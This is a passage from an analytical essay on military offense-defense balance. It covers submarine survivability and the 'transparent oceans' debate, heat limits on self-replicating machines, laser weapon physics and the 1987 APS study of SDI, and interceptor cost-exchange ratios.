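The defender has another advantage because one surviving submarine may be enough to retaliate. To have a 99 percent chance of destroying all ten submarines in a fleet, an attacker needs about a 99.9 percent chance against each one. It also has to locate all of them at nearly the same time, since the first attack warns the rest.

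An attacker could avoid the search by trailing each submarine from its port, as US submarines did with Soviet ones during the Cold War. But the defender can listen for followers near the port, or have the missile submarine lead them past hidden sensors. Trailing submarines with underwater drones would be difficult in the open ocean. Stefanick calculates that if drones can signal each other over only 10 kilometers, passing a submarine from one to the next across 10 million square kilometers would require about 100,000 drones.

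### The dispute over transparent oceans

Lieber and Press (2017) argue in *The New Era of Counterforce* that accurate weapons have made hardening less effective and that a revolution in remote sensing has made concealment less reliable. Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities. If counterforce became reliable, a country could hope to win a nuclear war by striking first, and its rivals would have a reason to build more weapons or fire them sooner.

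In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) replied that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for applying this to US missile submarines. A letter published by the American Physical Society objected that Lieber and Press had not compared searchers with hiders. Drones, jamming and anti-satellite weapons are improving too, so better sensors alone don't show that searchers will gain the advantage. These objections are strongest for submarines, because seawater hides them from radar and missile launchers on roads lack that protection.

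*The Standstill Conundrum* (2021) treats the threat to both mobile missiles and submarines as serious, and suggests that countries could respond by strengthening deterrence, building defenses or negotiating limits. *Transparent Oceans?* (2020), a report from the Australian National University, warns that by the 2050s missile submarines may find it impossible to avoid detection.

David Stupples, a professor of electronic engineering, expects AI to bring this about much sooner. Quadir reports that Stupples argues AI, sensor networks and autonomous vehicles are already ending the submarine's advantage. AI could combine weak signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that are each inconclusive alone. According to Asia Times, Stupples thinks the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s.

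A Chinese defense-industry study found that AI-assisted search could cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent, according to Chen (2025), in *AI could cut a submarine’s survival chance to 5%*. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) raised the possibility that the claim was psychological warfare. Edward Black and Sidharth Kaushal of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research group, pointed out that the system would need many linked layers of sensors and probably a lot of data on how each target sounds. Even if the figure were right, there would be a 23 percent chance that at least one of five submarines escaped.

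By contrast, Sanchez (2026), in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, examined quantum sensors, AI, satellites and advanced acoustics and found that only the use of AI to process passive sonar improved detection, and that the improvement was gradual. Sanchez considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades.

Stefanick's results support the same conclusion. AI systems for recognizing submarines still do worse as the signal gets weaker relative to the noise. They also need data, which a country can collect most easily in waters near its own coast, where it's trying to protect submarines. AI can also help produce convincing decoys, although a recording of a real submarine may already work well enough as one.

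The evidence for the next few decades favors the submarines, but we can infer less from it about technological maturity, when sensors might take very few resources to make. If sound spreads evenly, a submarine that emits half as much sound power can be heard over half the area, so the searcher needs twice as many sensors to cover the ocean. Whether the oceans become transparent would then depend on whether it's easier to halve a submarine's noise or to double the number of sensors. The submarine can't become quieter forever, since it has to push water aside to move, but it could drift or sit on the seabed. The defender could also destroy the sensors or flood them with decoys.

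### Heat from self-replicating machines

A mature power might build self-copying machines, which could produce sensors in huge numbers but could also be a weapon. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas studied how soon people would notice microscopic machines that consumed living things to make more machines, often called the "gray goo" scenario. He estimated that machines that copied themselves every 100 seconds could in theory consume the world's living matter in about two hours, if they were already spread around the planet and nothing else limited them.

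Heat would limit how fast self-replicating machines could multiply. Freitas assumed that building each kilogram of machines would release about 100 megajoules of heat, and calculated how long the last doubling of their population would take if the Earth had to stay below a given temperature. In this simplified model, which ignores the greenhouse effect, sunlight alone keeps the planet at about 8 °C.

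| Maximum average temperature | Last doubling at 100 megajoules per kilogram | Last doubling at 0.1 megajoules per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Machines that spread faster run hotter, so they are easier to detect. To stay hidden, they would have to slow down as they multiplied, so that their total heat stayed constant. By the same formula, at 100 megajoules per kilogram, the last doubling would have to take about 60 years to keep the warming to a tenth of a degree.

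The main weakness of this argument at technological maturity is that heat slows inefficient machines much more than the most efficient ones physics allows, as the second column of times shows. Machines that released only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram could grow 1,000 times faster for the same warming, which would cut the 60 years to about three weeks. Freitas knew of no design that efficient, but the physical minimum might be even lower.

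Blocked sunlight could also reveal the machines. Freitas considered solar-powered ones that float in the air. Instruments could detect a 1 percent dimming of the Sun, but that might come only about 3.5 hours before the machines blocked it completely. Dust monitors could give an earlier warning if they could tell the machines from ordinary dust. Machines on the seabed would warm nearby water, and the warming should be measurable before they had used a billionth of the carbon in the ocean.

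An attacker that wanted to destroy life, instead of turning it into more machines, could let its machines multiply quietly and then switch them all to destruction at once. To catch them earlier, Freitas proposed a permanent patrol of microscopic robots that would inspect every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year. The patrol would need roughly 10²¹ robots, but they would fit into 1,000 cubic meters and use about 10 gigawatts, around a thousandth of humanity's power use at the time.

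Freitas thought the defender would have three advantages while the attacking machines were still multiplying. It could build its own robots in advance, those robots would not need to copy themselves or hide, and breaking a complex machine takes fewer resources than building one. The ease of destruction helps the defender here because the attacker has to build its machines first. Once the machines stop multiplying and start destroying, only the advance preparation remains fully effective.

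## What physics allows lasers and other beam weapons to do

A beam of light is the fastest way to attack a target once a sensor has found it. A laser produces light of nearly a single wavelength, with its waves in step, so a mirror can focus it on a small, distant spot. The beam arrives without warning and costs little more than the energy it uses. An attacker can use a laser to burn satellites or habitats, and a defender can use one to burn incoming missiles.

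### From the power source to the target

A laser turns part of the electrical or chemical energy supplied to it into light and the rest into heat. At 40 percent efficiency, it makes 1.5 joules of heat for every joule of light. A spacecraft with a 1-gigawatt beam would then need more than 3 square kilometers of radiators to shed that heat at room temperature. It would need less area if the radiators ran much hotter or the ship stored the heat during a short battle.

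The light waves also have to stay in step to form the smallest possible spot. If imperfections in the laser or mirror double the spot's width, each square meter of the spot receives a quarter as much energy.

On Earth, a laser beam loses energy in the air, and the target reflects some of what arrives. Suppose half of a 100-kilowatt beam gets through the air and the target absorbs 30 percent of that, or 15 kilowatts. Melting a hole 10 centimeters wide in 3 millimeters of aluminum takes about 65 kilojoules, so the beam has to stay on the same spot for a little over 4 seconds.

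A beam can stop a target without destroying all of it. Rajan Kochhar, a retired Indian general quoted in Business Standard's *A laser dome* (2026), says a small amount of heat in the right place can be enough, for instance if it makes the motor, fuel system or a control surface fail.

### How far a beam can stay narrow

Even a perfect laser's beam eventually spreads out, because light is a wave. This spreading, called diffraction, limits how small a spot the beam can make.

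Suppose a mirror of width *d* focuses light of wavelength *λ* on a target at distance *D*. Light from every part of the mirror arrives in step at the center of the spot, so the waves reinforce each other. At a distance *x* to one side of the center, light from one edge of the mirror has to travel farther than light from the other edge, by about *xd/D*. When this difference equals one wavelength, light from each point in one half of the mirror is half a wavelength out of step with light from a matching point in the other half, and the two cancel. The bright spot therefore ends at about *x* = *λD/d*. This simple argument applies to a long strip. A round mirror is narrower toward its edges, which makes the spot slightly larger:

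spot radius ≈ 1.22 × *λD/d*

A 10-meter mirror focusing light with a wavelength of 1 micrometer on a target one light-second away produces a spot with a radius of about 37 meters, which contains around 84 percent of the light. The table shows what a perfect 1-gigawatt beam, about the output of a large power station, would deliver on average within the spot.

| Distance | Spot radius | Power per square meter |
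|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 12 cm | 18 gigawatts |
| 36,000 km (geostationary orbit) | 4.4 m | 14 megawatts |
| 1 light-second (300,000 km) | 37 m | 200 kilowatts |
| 1 light-minute | 2.2 km | 55 watts |

At one light-second, a black surface that radiated only from the side facing the beam would get no hotter than about 1,100 °C, which is enough to melt aluminum but not steel. At one light-minute, the beam would be only 4 percent as strong as sunlight near Earth.

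Diffraction also makes a beam harder to dodge by widening it. The large ship that could dodge a very narrow beam from 7 light-seconds away would have to be about 21 light-seconds away to get completely out of this wider one. At that distance, though, the beam is only a third as intense as sunlight, so the ship doesn't need to dodge.

The power per square meter is proportional to *Pd²/(λ²D²)*, where *P* is the power of the beam. Making the mirror ten times as wide therefore has the same effect as multiplying the power by 100. Many small mirrors can act as one large mirror if they keep their light in phase. Under the same formula, beam weapons would need arrays wider than planets to work between stars.

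Shorter wavelengths also help, but the mirror must be accurate to a small fraction of the wavelength. For 1-micrometer light, a tenth of a wavelength is 100 nanometers. For X-rays with a wavelength of 1 nanometer, it is about the width of an atom, so no surface made of atoms could be smooth enough for an ordinary mirror to focus them. X-rays can still reflect at very shallow angles, where the surface can be rougher, but large mirrors that work this way are much harder to build.

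### What the air does to a beam

Air absorbs and scatters light. Water vapor mainly absorbs longer wavelengths, while air molecules scatter shorter ones. In *Report to the APS [American Physical Society] of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (1987), Bloembergen, Patel and Avizonis examined whether beams could stop nuclear missiles. They put the best wavelengths for passing through air at 0.4 to 1.0 micrometers.

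Air turbulence bends different parts of a laser beam by different amounts. To correct this, a sensor measures how the air distorts light from a source near the target, and small motors bend the laser's mirror to cancel the distortion. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that a ground-based laser for missile defense would need more than 10,000 of these motors, adjusting about 1,000 times a second. Experiments at the time had succeeded at low power with fewer than 100 motors.

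A strong beam also heats the air it passes through. The hot air expands and acts like a lens that spreads the light, an effect called thermal blooming. Beyond a certain power, a stronger beam can deliver less energy to the target. A wider mirror helps because it spreads the beam over more air before the light comes to a focus, and wind helps by bringing in cool air.

Clouds can block the beam completely. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated from weather statistics that five lasers in places with independent weather would give a 99.7 percent chance that at least one had a usable sky, and seven would give 99.97 percent. Both figures imply that an average site is unusable about 31 percent of the time, since 0.31⁵ is about 0.003. The defender must therefore build five to seven lasers to be confident that the weather will leave at least one usable.

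Other beams do even worse in air. Nuclear explosions can power X-ray lasers, but the atmosphere limits them to altitudes above about 80 kilometers. A neutral particle beam consists of fast hydrogen atoms, which can penetrate deep into a missile and disrupt its electronics. Below about 120 kilometers, collisions with air strip the atoms of their electrons, and Earth's magnetic field then bends the beam away. The magnetic field also bends electron beams, unless a laser first creates a channel of charged gas to guide them. Researchers guided a beam this way over 95 meters, but a weapon would need a range of hundreds or thousands of kilometers.

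A settlement under a thick atmosphere therefore has some protection that a habitat in space lacks, but the air also obstructs the lasers that the settlement fires upward.

### How a target can protect itself

A shiny surface reflects part of the beam. High-power lasers depend on this, because their mirrors must survive the beam they direct. Bloembergen and colleagues considered a 1-gigawatt beam striking a mirror of 100 square centimeters inside the laser. With a coating that absorbs less than one part in 10,000 of the light, the mirror absorbs less than 1 kilowatt per square centimeter, which cooling might be able to handle.

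A missile would have trouble protecting itself this well. It would have to keep its whole surface clean during launch, and a coating that reflects one wavelength may absorb another. Once part of the coating burns off, the metal beneath absorbs more heat.

A target can also spin to spread the heat. If the beam is as wide as a cylindrical missile, spinning spreads the energy around the whole circumference, which is about three times the missile's width. For this to work, the missile has to turn at least once in the time the beam would need to burn through.

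An ablative coating can also protect the metal by burning away. Vaporizing carbon takes about 60 kilojoules per gram. A carbon layer of 1 gram per square centimeter, about half a centimeter thick, could in principle absorb about 70 times the energy needed to melt 3 millimeters of aluminum. Real coatings absorb less because pieces can break off before they vaporize.

The coating's weight reduces the number of warheads the missile can carry. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987) gives two estimates for a large Soviet missile with ten warheads. Gregory Canavan, a physicist at Los Alamos National Laboratory, assumed 2 grams of coating per square centimeter and found that the missile could carry only 30 to 50 percent of its warheads. Nicolaas Bloembergen and Kumar Patel, who led the APS study, assumed 1 gram per square centimeter, or about 3 tons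 in total, and found that it could carry 60 to 70 percent. By either estimate, a defense could remove a large part of the attack without firing, because the attacker would have to carry coating in place of warheads.

A laser can keep firing as long as it has power, but an attacker can also send more targets than it has time to destroy. Suppose a laser reaches 10 kilometers and needs 5 seconds for each target. Rockets flying straight toward it at 300 meters per second cross that distance in 33 seconds, so the laser can destroy six of them. If a coating triples the time needed for each rocket, the laser can destroy only two. At 5 seconds each, it could destroy 40 drones flying at 50 meters per second.

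### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The United States first examined all of these limits together in the 1980s. On March 23, 1983, President Ronald Reagan called on American scientists to find a way to destroy nuclear missiles before they could reach the country. The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), considered lasers and particle beams in space, and lasers on the ground whose beams would reflect off mirrors in orbit to reach their targets.

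The best time to attack a missile is the boost phase, while its engines are still burning. The exhaust is easy to see, and destroying the missile also destroys all its warheads. Afterward, the missile can release its warheads along with many lightweight decoys that look like warheads to a sensor. Bloembergen and colleagues estimated that the Soviet Union could deploy half a million or more warheads and decoys. Even if a defense destroyed 80 percent of the missiles in the boost phase, at least 100,000 objects would remain.

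But the boost phase is short. Most missiles of the time took up to five minutes to reach full speed, and a redesigned missile might take only 60 to 100 seconds. To destroy 1,000 missiles in 100 seconds, the defender would have to destroy ten every second.

According to Physics Today, the APS council authorized its study in November 1983, hoping that the study group would have access to classified information. The group's 16 members came from universities, companies, the military and weapons laboratories. Private foundations paid for the work, and the government's SDI Organization gave the group classified briefings. The study took 18 months. The government then spent more than six months checking the report for classified information before releasing it in April 1987 with some deletions, including details of how an attacker might respond. The group examined the physics and engineering of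 beam weapons but did not estimate what a defense would cost.

### How far the devices of 1987 fell short

The group found that most of the important parts needed to improve at least 100-fold. The table compares what existed with what a defense against missiles in the boost phase would need. Excimer lasers use short-lived molecules to produce pulses of ultraviolet light, and free-electron lasers make light by sending fast electrons through a varying magnetic field.

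| Device | Demonstrated | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | More than 1 megawatt | About 20 megawatts |
| Iodine chemical laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more |
| Excimer laser | 10 kilojoules per pulse | At least 100 megajoules |
| Free-electron laser at 1 micrometer | Peak power of about 1 megawatt | Average power of at least 1 gigawatt |
| Neutral particle beam | A hundredth of the required current | About 0.1 amperes at a few hundred million volts |

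The first row uses a corrected figure. The version released in April listed the demonstrated power as just over 200 kilowatts and the required increase as at least a hundredfold. Bloembergen and Patel later blamed changing secrecy rules for a clerical error and reduced the required increase to a factor of 20. They added that the best existing design couldn't be made much larger, so a more powerful laser would need a different design.

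The group concluded that it would take at least a decade of intensive research just to learn whether the weapons could work. It also doubted that the defense could survive an attack. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so an enemy has much longer to aim at them than at a missile. Their sensors and mirrors are also easier to damage with heat than a hardened missile is. A laser too weak to stop missiles could therefore still destroy the defense's satellites.

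Improvements in lasers would help both sides, which was a serious problem for the defense. The Soviet Union could use a better laser to attack American mirrors in space before launching its missiles.

### The dispute over the study

Supporters of SDI quickly disputed the physicists' study. Writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, Holmes (1987) argued in *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* that the physicists had not supported their claims about whether the defense would survive or how long it would take to develop.

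The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987) collected several replies to the report. The organization praised the technical chapters but called the conclusions subjective and "unduly pessimistic". It also cited recent progress by researchers, who had shortened the wavelength of a free-electron laser by a factor of 800 and produced a continuous ion source with 50 percent more current than a particle beam would need.

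Canavan and Lowell Wood, a physicist at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, told members of Congress that the report contained errors by factors of 10 to 100, all of which made defense look harder. Frederick Seitz, a former APS president who chaired SDI's science advisory committee, made the same complaint. The critics were right about the power of existing chemical lasers, but most of their other disagreements with the report came from assumptions about how the defense would work.

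The excimer laser shows how this happened. Both sides accepted that a pulse of about 5 kilojoules per square centimeter could break a missile. Canavan assumed a spot 10 centimeters in radius, which requires about 1.6 megajoules. Because some energy would be lost on the way, the laser would have to produce about 6 megajoules per pulse. Bloembergen and Patel thought the long path through the air and between mirrors would make the spot's area at least 10 to 20 times larger. The missile would then have to receive about 25 megajoules, so the laser would have to produce 100.

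Canavan also disagreed with Bloembergen and Patel about whether one ground laser should attack every missile or many lasers should divide the targets. He argued that a 4-megawatt free-electron laser in space could replace a 20-megawatt chemical laser, even with a 4-meter mirror instead of a 10-meter one. The diffraction formula supports this comparison. The free-electron laser's lower power and smaller mirror reduce the beam's intensity at a given distance by a factor of about 31, but its shorter wavelength, 0.5 micrometers instead of 2.7, increases it by a factor of 29. Bloembergen and Patel replied that their requirement of 1 gigawatt was for a single laser on the ground, whose light would have to travel much farther.

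Using more satellites would bring each laser closer to its targets and reduce the power it needed. With 100 satellites, by Canavan's calculation, each would cover an area with a radius of about 740 kilometers. But Bloembergen and Patel thought that satellites in lower orbits would be harder to protect, and most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth when an attack began.

Both chairs said the only disagreement was about the values to put into the equations, not about the equations themselves or the basic physics. One member of the study group, Petras Avizonis of the Air Force Weapons Laboratory, told a newspaper that no fundamental law prevented such weapons from working. It was still unknown whether they would be effective.

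The shortfalls in the table matter little for technologically mature powers, which could close them with better engineering. Canavan's smaller spots would also be a reasonable guide to what a mature laser could do under good conditions. But the attacker's missiles would also have the best coatings, engines and decoys. The study is more useful as evidence that a laser defense has to find, track and burn every missile in a few minutes, while its enemy can spend years preparing to attack the satellites.

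SDI never put a laser defense into service. The US Air Force later built an iodine laser into a Boeing 747. The laser produced about a megawatt, roughly 200 times the power of the iodine laser in the 1987 study, and destroyed a ballistic missile in flight during a test in February 2010. The government canceled the program soon afterward, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly dangerously close to enemy launch sites.

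### Lasers in service by 2026

The lasers now in service work over a few kilometers, not thousands, and mainly defend against drones, rockets and mortar shells. The Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD and Rafael Deliver First Operational High-Power Laser System* (2025) announced the delivery of the Iron Beam laser to the Israeli military on December 28, 2025. Iron Beam had shot down all three kinds of target in tests, according to The Times of Israel's *'Historic occasion changes the rules of the game'* (2025).

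Iron Beam is a 100-kilowatt laser with a range of up to 10 kilometers, depending on the target and the weather. Business Standard reports that fog, dust, smoke and heavy rain make it less effective. Greenberg (2026), in *Israel tests Iron Dome with Iron Beam, pairing missiles with laser pulses*, reports that it should disable a target within four to five seconds of locking on.

The Jerusalem Post reports that the beam is 450 millimeters wide. At a wavelength of 1 micrometer, a perfect beam of this width would have a spot radius of about 2.7 centimeters at 10 kilometers and deliver around 3.6 kilowatts per square centimeter, enough to burn through thin metal quickly. Diffraction alone therefore doesn't explain the 10-kilometer limit. Air and the difficulty of holding the beam steady probably matter more. At 1,000 kilometers, however, even a perfect beam would spread to a radius of 2.7 meters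 and be less than three times as strong as sunlight.

Rafael, which makes Iron Beam, also has a 50-kilowatt vehicle-mounted version with a 250-millimeter mirror. At the same distance, it can deliver only about 15 percent as much power per square centimeter as the larger system, because its laser is less powerful and its mirror is smaller.

Israel uses Iron Beam alongside missiles. In 2026 the military tested it with an upgraded Iron Dome, its interceptor missile system. One control center can now choose a laser or a missile for each target, and the defense ministry said the upgrade would help against large salvos. Kochhar also expects lasers to work with interceptors instead of replacing them, which makes sense because weather and time limit what lasers can do. Aviation Week's *Rafael Sees Lasers Downing Ballistic Missiles, Eyes Golden Dome* reports that Rafael's chairman, Yuval Steinitz,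 expects a larger version to stop ballistic missiles in the coming years, but Rafael would be the company selling it.

Britain's DragonFire, a laser of about 50 kilowatts, is not yet in regular service, and the government keeps its range secret. Ruitenberg (2025), in *UK Royal Navy to equip MBDA’s drone-frying lasers by 2027*, reported a contract worth about $414 million to fit it to warships by 2027. Thomas (2026), in *UK official fails to confirm 2027 timeline for Type 45 lasers*, reported that an official declined to confirm the 2027 date in July 2026. But in November, Servaes (2026), in *UK Eyes Ground-Based Role for DragonFire Laser Weapon After Counter-Drone Naval Trials*, reported that Britain still planned to install the laser on a Type 45 destroyer in 2027 and was also considering a land-based version.

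The US Navy has a laser of about 60 kilowatts, HELIOS, on the destroyer USS *Preble*, but has published little about its performance. *Faster fielding of laser weapons key to future fights* (Ceder, 2026) reported that the Navy's top officer had ordered the service to get high-energy lasers to sailors sooner. *Army Wants High-Energy Laser Weapons* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the Army wants lasers it can move from one vehicle to another.

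The United States may also have used lasers in combat. De Lira (2026), in *EUA estão usando armas a laser para abater drones e foguetes*, relayed a New York Post report that American forces were shooting down drones and rockets with lasers in the Strait of Hormuz. The report relied on sources in the US Department of War, so it is weaker evidence than an official record of interceptions.

### What has improved and what cannot

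The 1987 study put the overall efficiency of excimer lasers at 2 to 7 percent. Modern fiber lasers, which produce light inside thin strands of glass, can turn a third or more of their electricity into light. They therefore need smaller generators and produce much less waste heat for the same beam. Engineers can also combine the light of many small lasers into one strong beam, a technique the APS group knew only from low-power experiments. Better sensors and computers make it easier to track a target and correct for turbulence.

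Diffraction spreads a laser beam just as much today as it did in 1987 if the mirror and wavelength are the same. Better technology can provide wider mirrors, shorter wavelengths and more power, but with a given mirror and wavelength, doubling the distance will always require four times the power to produce the same intensity on the target.

A laser also needs a clear line of sight. If its mirror is 20 meters above the sea, a missile flying 5 meters above the water first comes into view about 24 kilometers away. At 1,000 meters per second, the missile arrives 24 seconds later. A more powerful laser can burn through the missile faster, but it still can't hit the missile before it clears the horizon. An aircraft or a mirror in orbit has a longer line of sight, but the enemy can attack it.

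In open space, where no air or horizon blocks the beam, mirror width may matter most. A defender can build a very large array at home, while an attacking fleet has to carry its mirrors. If a habitat has a 100-meter mirror and an approaching ship has a 10-meter one, the habitat can do the same damage from ten times as far away with a beam of equal power. The attacker could avoid this disadvantage by staying home and building its own large array. If two such arrays were used against each other, any habitat or planet that couldn't dodge would be vulnerable, whichever side it belonged to.

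## The cost of an interceptor against the cost of what it stops

Most defenses that protect cities and ships today fire missiles that can be used only once. Such a defense can hit nearly everything that approaches and still lose a long war if every hit costs far more than the weapon it destroys. The cost-exchange ratio measures this disadvantage. It is what the defender spends to stop one more attacking weapon, divided by what that weapon cost.

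The cost-exchange ratio divides the defender's spending by the attacker's, so it moves in the opposite direction to the offense-defense balance. A ratio above one means that adding to the attack is cheaper than adding to the defense.

### Building up the ratio

Suppose a weapon costs *w*, an interceptor costs *i*, and the defender fires *n* interceptors at everything that looks like a weapon. The attacker sends *k* decoys with each weapon, at a price of *f* each, and the defender can't tell them apart. Then:

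cost-exchange ratio = *n* × *i* × (1 + *k*) / (*w* + *k* × *f*)

The number of interceptors needed for each weapon depends on how reliable they are. If each interceptor hits with probability *p*, a weapon gets past *n* of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 80 percent, two interceptors fired at each weapon let 4 percent of the weapons through, and three let 0.8 percent through.

The benefit of firing extra interceptors at a target depends on their misses being independent. If one interceptor misses because its sensor can't see that kind of target, the next one will probably miss too, and the extra shots are wasted.

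A Russian Shahed-type attack drone costs roughly $40,000, and the newest interceptor missile for the American Patriot system costs roughly $4 million. If each missile has an 80 percent chance of hitting, a defender who wants to stop 99 percent of the drones has to fire three missiles at each one, which costs $12 million per drone. If the defender has time to check whether each missile hit before firing another, the average falls to 1.24 missiles per drone.

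In the last two rows below, a small interceptor drone replaces the missile. The drone costs $4,000 and hits only half the time. The decoy in the third row costs $10,000.

| Defense | Average shots per attacking drone | Cost to the defender | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles, all fired at once | 3 | $12 million | 300 |
| Missiles, one at a time | 1.24 | $5 million | 124 |
| Missiles, all at once, with one decoy per drone | 6 | $24 million | 480 |
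| Interceptor drones, all at once | 7 | $28,000 | 0.7 |
| Interceptor drones, one at a time | 2 | $8,000 | 0.2 |

The less reliable interceptor does much better, because it costs a thousandth as much and the defender needs only about twice as many.

### When an unfavorable ratio is worth paying

The formula leaves out the value of whatever the weapon would have hit. Spending $12 million to stop the drone is clearly worthwhile, even at a ratio of 300, if it would otherwise do $100 million of damage to a power station, but not if it is heading for a $1 million warehouse. This reasoning is built into Israel's Iron Dome, which calculates where each rocket will land and doesn't fire at those that will fall on open ground.

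Costlow (2022), in *A Curious Criterion*, makes this argument for missile defense in general. If the United States shot down ten North Korean warheads on their way to its cities, nobody would complain that the interceptors had cost more than the missiles. Costlow also points out that governments don't apply the same test to other weapons. The aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* cost about $13 billion, and the missiles that could sink it surely cost far less.

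The argument works for a single attack, but in a long war the defender could run out of missiles even if every shot were worth its price. An attacker with $1 billion can buy 25,000 of the drones in the example, and firing three missiles at each would cost $300 billion. The attacker gains even from drones that never reach their targets, because each one uses up $12 million worth of missiles.

A defender can accept a bad cost ratio if it is much richer than the attacker, or if the attacker has only a few weapons and can't easily build more. A defense can also deter attacks that it couldn't fully stop. Costlow imagines a defense that can defeat 200 missiles. An enemy would have to launch more than that to overwhelm it, and an attack that large might look like the start of a nuclear war and bring retaliation.

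### Nitze's criteria

Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser to President Reagan, made the cost ratio a test for SDI. He announced in Philadelphia in February 1985 that a missile defense would have to be feasible, survivable and "cost-effective at the margin" (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). A defense is survivable if it keeps working when the enemy attacks it directly, and cost-effective at the margin if expanding it costs less than the extra weapons and countermeasures that would overcome it.

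"At the margin" means that the test counts only the cost of the next addition, not money already spent. If a program spends $50 billion on development and then buys 1,000 interceptors at $10 million each, the average cost is $60 million, but one more costs only $10 million. Nitze worried that if the Soviet Union could add missiles for less than the United States paid to stop them, a defense would encourage it to build more.

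Soviet officials were already arguing that SDI would force them to increase their missile force instead of reducing it, according to a private note that Deputy Secretary of State Kenneth Dam dictated a week after the speech. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech quotes him.

Supporters of SDI thought it could pass the test. The Heritage Foundation's 1985 paper *In the Key Battle of Comparative Costs, Strategic Defense Is a Winner* argued that the cost-exchange ratio was no longer a good reason to oppose the program. It also cited a Soviet claim that countermeasures would cost only 1 or 2 percent as much as the defense. According to Costlow, Nitze believed existing American technology failed the test but thought an unexpected breakthrough was possible.

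Costlow objects that Nitze's test assumes the enemy knows the real cost ratio, wants to respond and has the money to do so. It also assumes the enemy does not already believe it can get through the defense, though Russian officials say they can. These doubts are reasonable for particular governments but weaker at technological maturity, because two mature powers with equal resources would know what each other's weapons cost and could afford to respond. The test therefore suits them better than it suited the rivals of 1985.

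### Why interceptors in orbit are so numerous

A missile is easiest to stop during its short boost phase, which takes place over the attacker's own territory. Interceptors in orbit can pass over that territory without permission. But a satellite in low orbit circles the Earth about every 90 minutes, so at any moment most of the interceptors are out of reach of any given launch site. The share within reach is called the absentee ratio.

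Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimated how many interceptors different threats would require, using a model that Canavan and another physicist, Edward Teller, published in 1990. In effect, the model divides the area the satellites pass over by the area that one interceptor can reach in time:

interceptors needed = missiles × *A* / π(*vt* + *r*)²

*A* is the area of the band of the Earth that the satellites cover, *v* is the interceptor's speed, *t* is the time it has to reach its target, and *r* is the radius of the area the missiles take off from.

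Suppose a defender faces four North Korean missiles whose engines burn for 100 seconds, a shorter burn than North Korea can probably manage now. If the defender needs 30 seconds to detect the launch and release an interceptor, 70 seconds of the burn remain. At 4 kilometers per second, the interceptor can travel 280 kilometers in that time, so it covers a circle of about 246,000 square kilometers. The orbiting interceptors pass over a band of 348 million square kilometers, from 43 degrees south to 43 degrees north. The defender therefore needs about 1,400 interceptors in orbit to have one in range, and more than 5,600 for the four missiles.

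The area an interceptor can reach grows with the square of the time it has to fly, so a few seconds make a large difference. If releasing the interceptors takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the number needed rises from about 5,600 to 9,100. At 15 seconds it falls to 3,800, but nobody would have time to check whether the launch was peaceful.

The defender needs fewer interceptors if they are faster, but faster interceptors need much more fuel. At 8 kilometers per second, about 1,400 would be enough for all four missiles. But each satellite would weigh 5,420 kilograms instead of 715, so the defender would have to launch almost twice the total mass.

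Lair and colleagues repeated the calculation for a Chinese missile field and for Russia's new heavy missile, the Sarmat. The figures below are based on a 30-second delay, a speed of 4 kilometers per second and one interceptor for each missile.

| Threat | Missiles | Time before the last useful intercept | Interceptors | Initial cost | Cost per missile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-burning North Korean missiles | 4 | 100 s | 5,646 | $24 billion | $6.1 billion |
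| Chinese silo field at Hami | 110 | 190 s | 27,319 | $118 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Russian Sarmat field | 34 | 345 s | 2,646 | $11 billion | $0.3 billion |

The Sarmat figure looks relatively good for the defender because it counts intercepts up to 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time the missile may have released most of its warheads. All three costs are based on a price of $1.3 million per interceptor, which Lair and colleagues consider unrealistically low. The US Navy's SM-3 Block IIA, an existing missile that intercepts targets in space, costs $27 million to $30 million.

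The same satellites pass over other launch sites at similar latitudes. Adding missiles at a distant site may therefore require no extra interceptors, while each missile added at the most crowded site requires hundreds more. An attacker who wants to overwhelm the defense should put its missiles close together, even though it would spread them out to protect them from a strike on the ground.

The attacker can also build missiles that burn faster. Richard Garwin, a physicist who criticized the original proposal, estimated that making a missile burn out in 100 seconds would add only 5 percent to its weight. By the same formula, the shorter burn would raise the number of interceptors needed against the Chinese field from about 27,000 to 130,000.

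### The American Physical Society's study

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) examined whether the United States could stop even a small North Korean attack within the next 15 years. It considered attacks with one missile and with a salvo of ten, but not the larger and more advanced Russian and Chinese forces.

The study assumed that interceptors in orbit would accelerate at an average of ten times Earth's gravity and reach a final speed of 4 kilometers per second. It considered two North Korean missiles, the liquid-fueled Hwasong-15, which burns for 289 seconds, and the solid-fueled Hwasong-18, which burns for about 170 seconds.

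| Missile | One missile, no time to decide | Ten missiles, no time to decide | One missile, 30 seconds to decide | Ten missiles, 30 seconds to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwasong-15 | 400 | 4,000 | 500 | 5,500 |
| Hwasong-18 | 1,600 | 16,000 | 3,600 | 36,000 |

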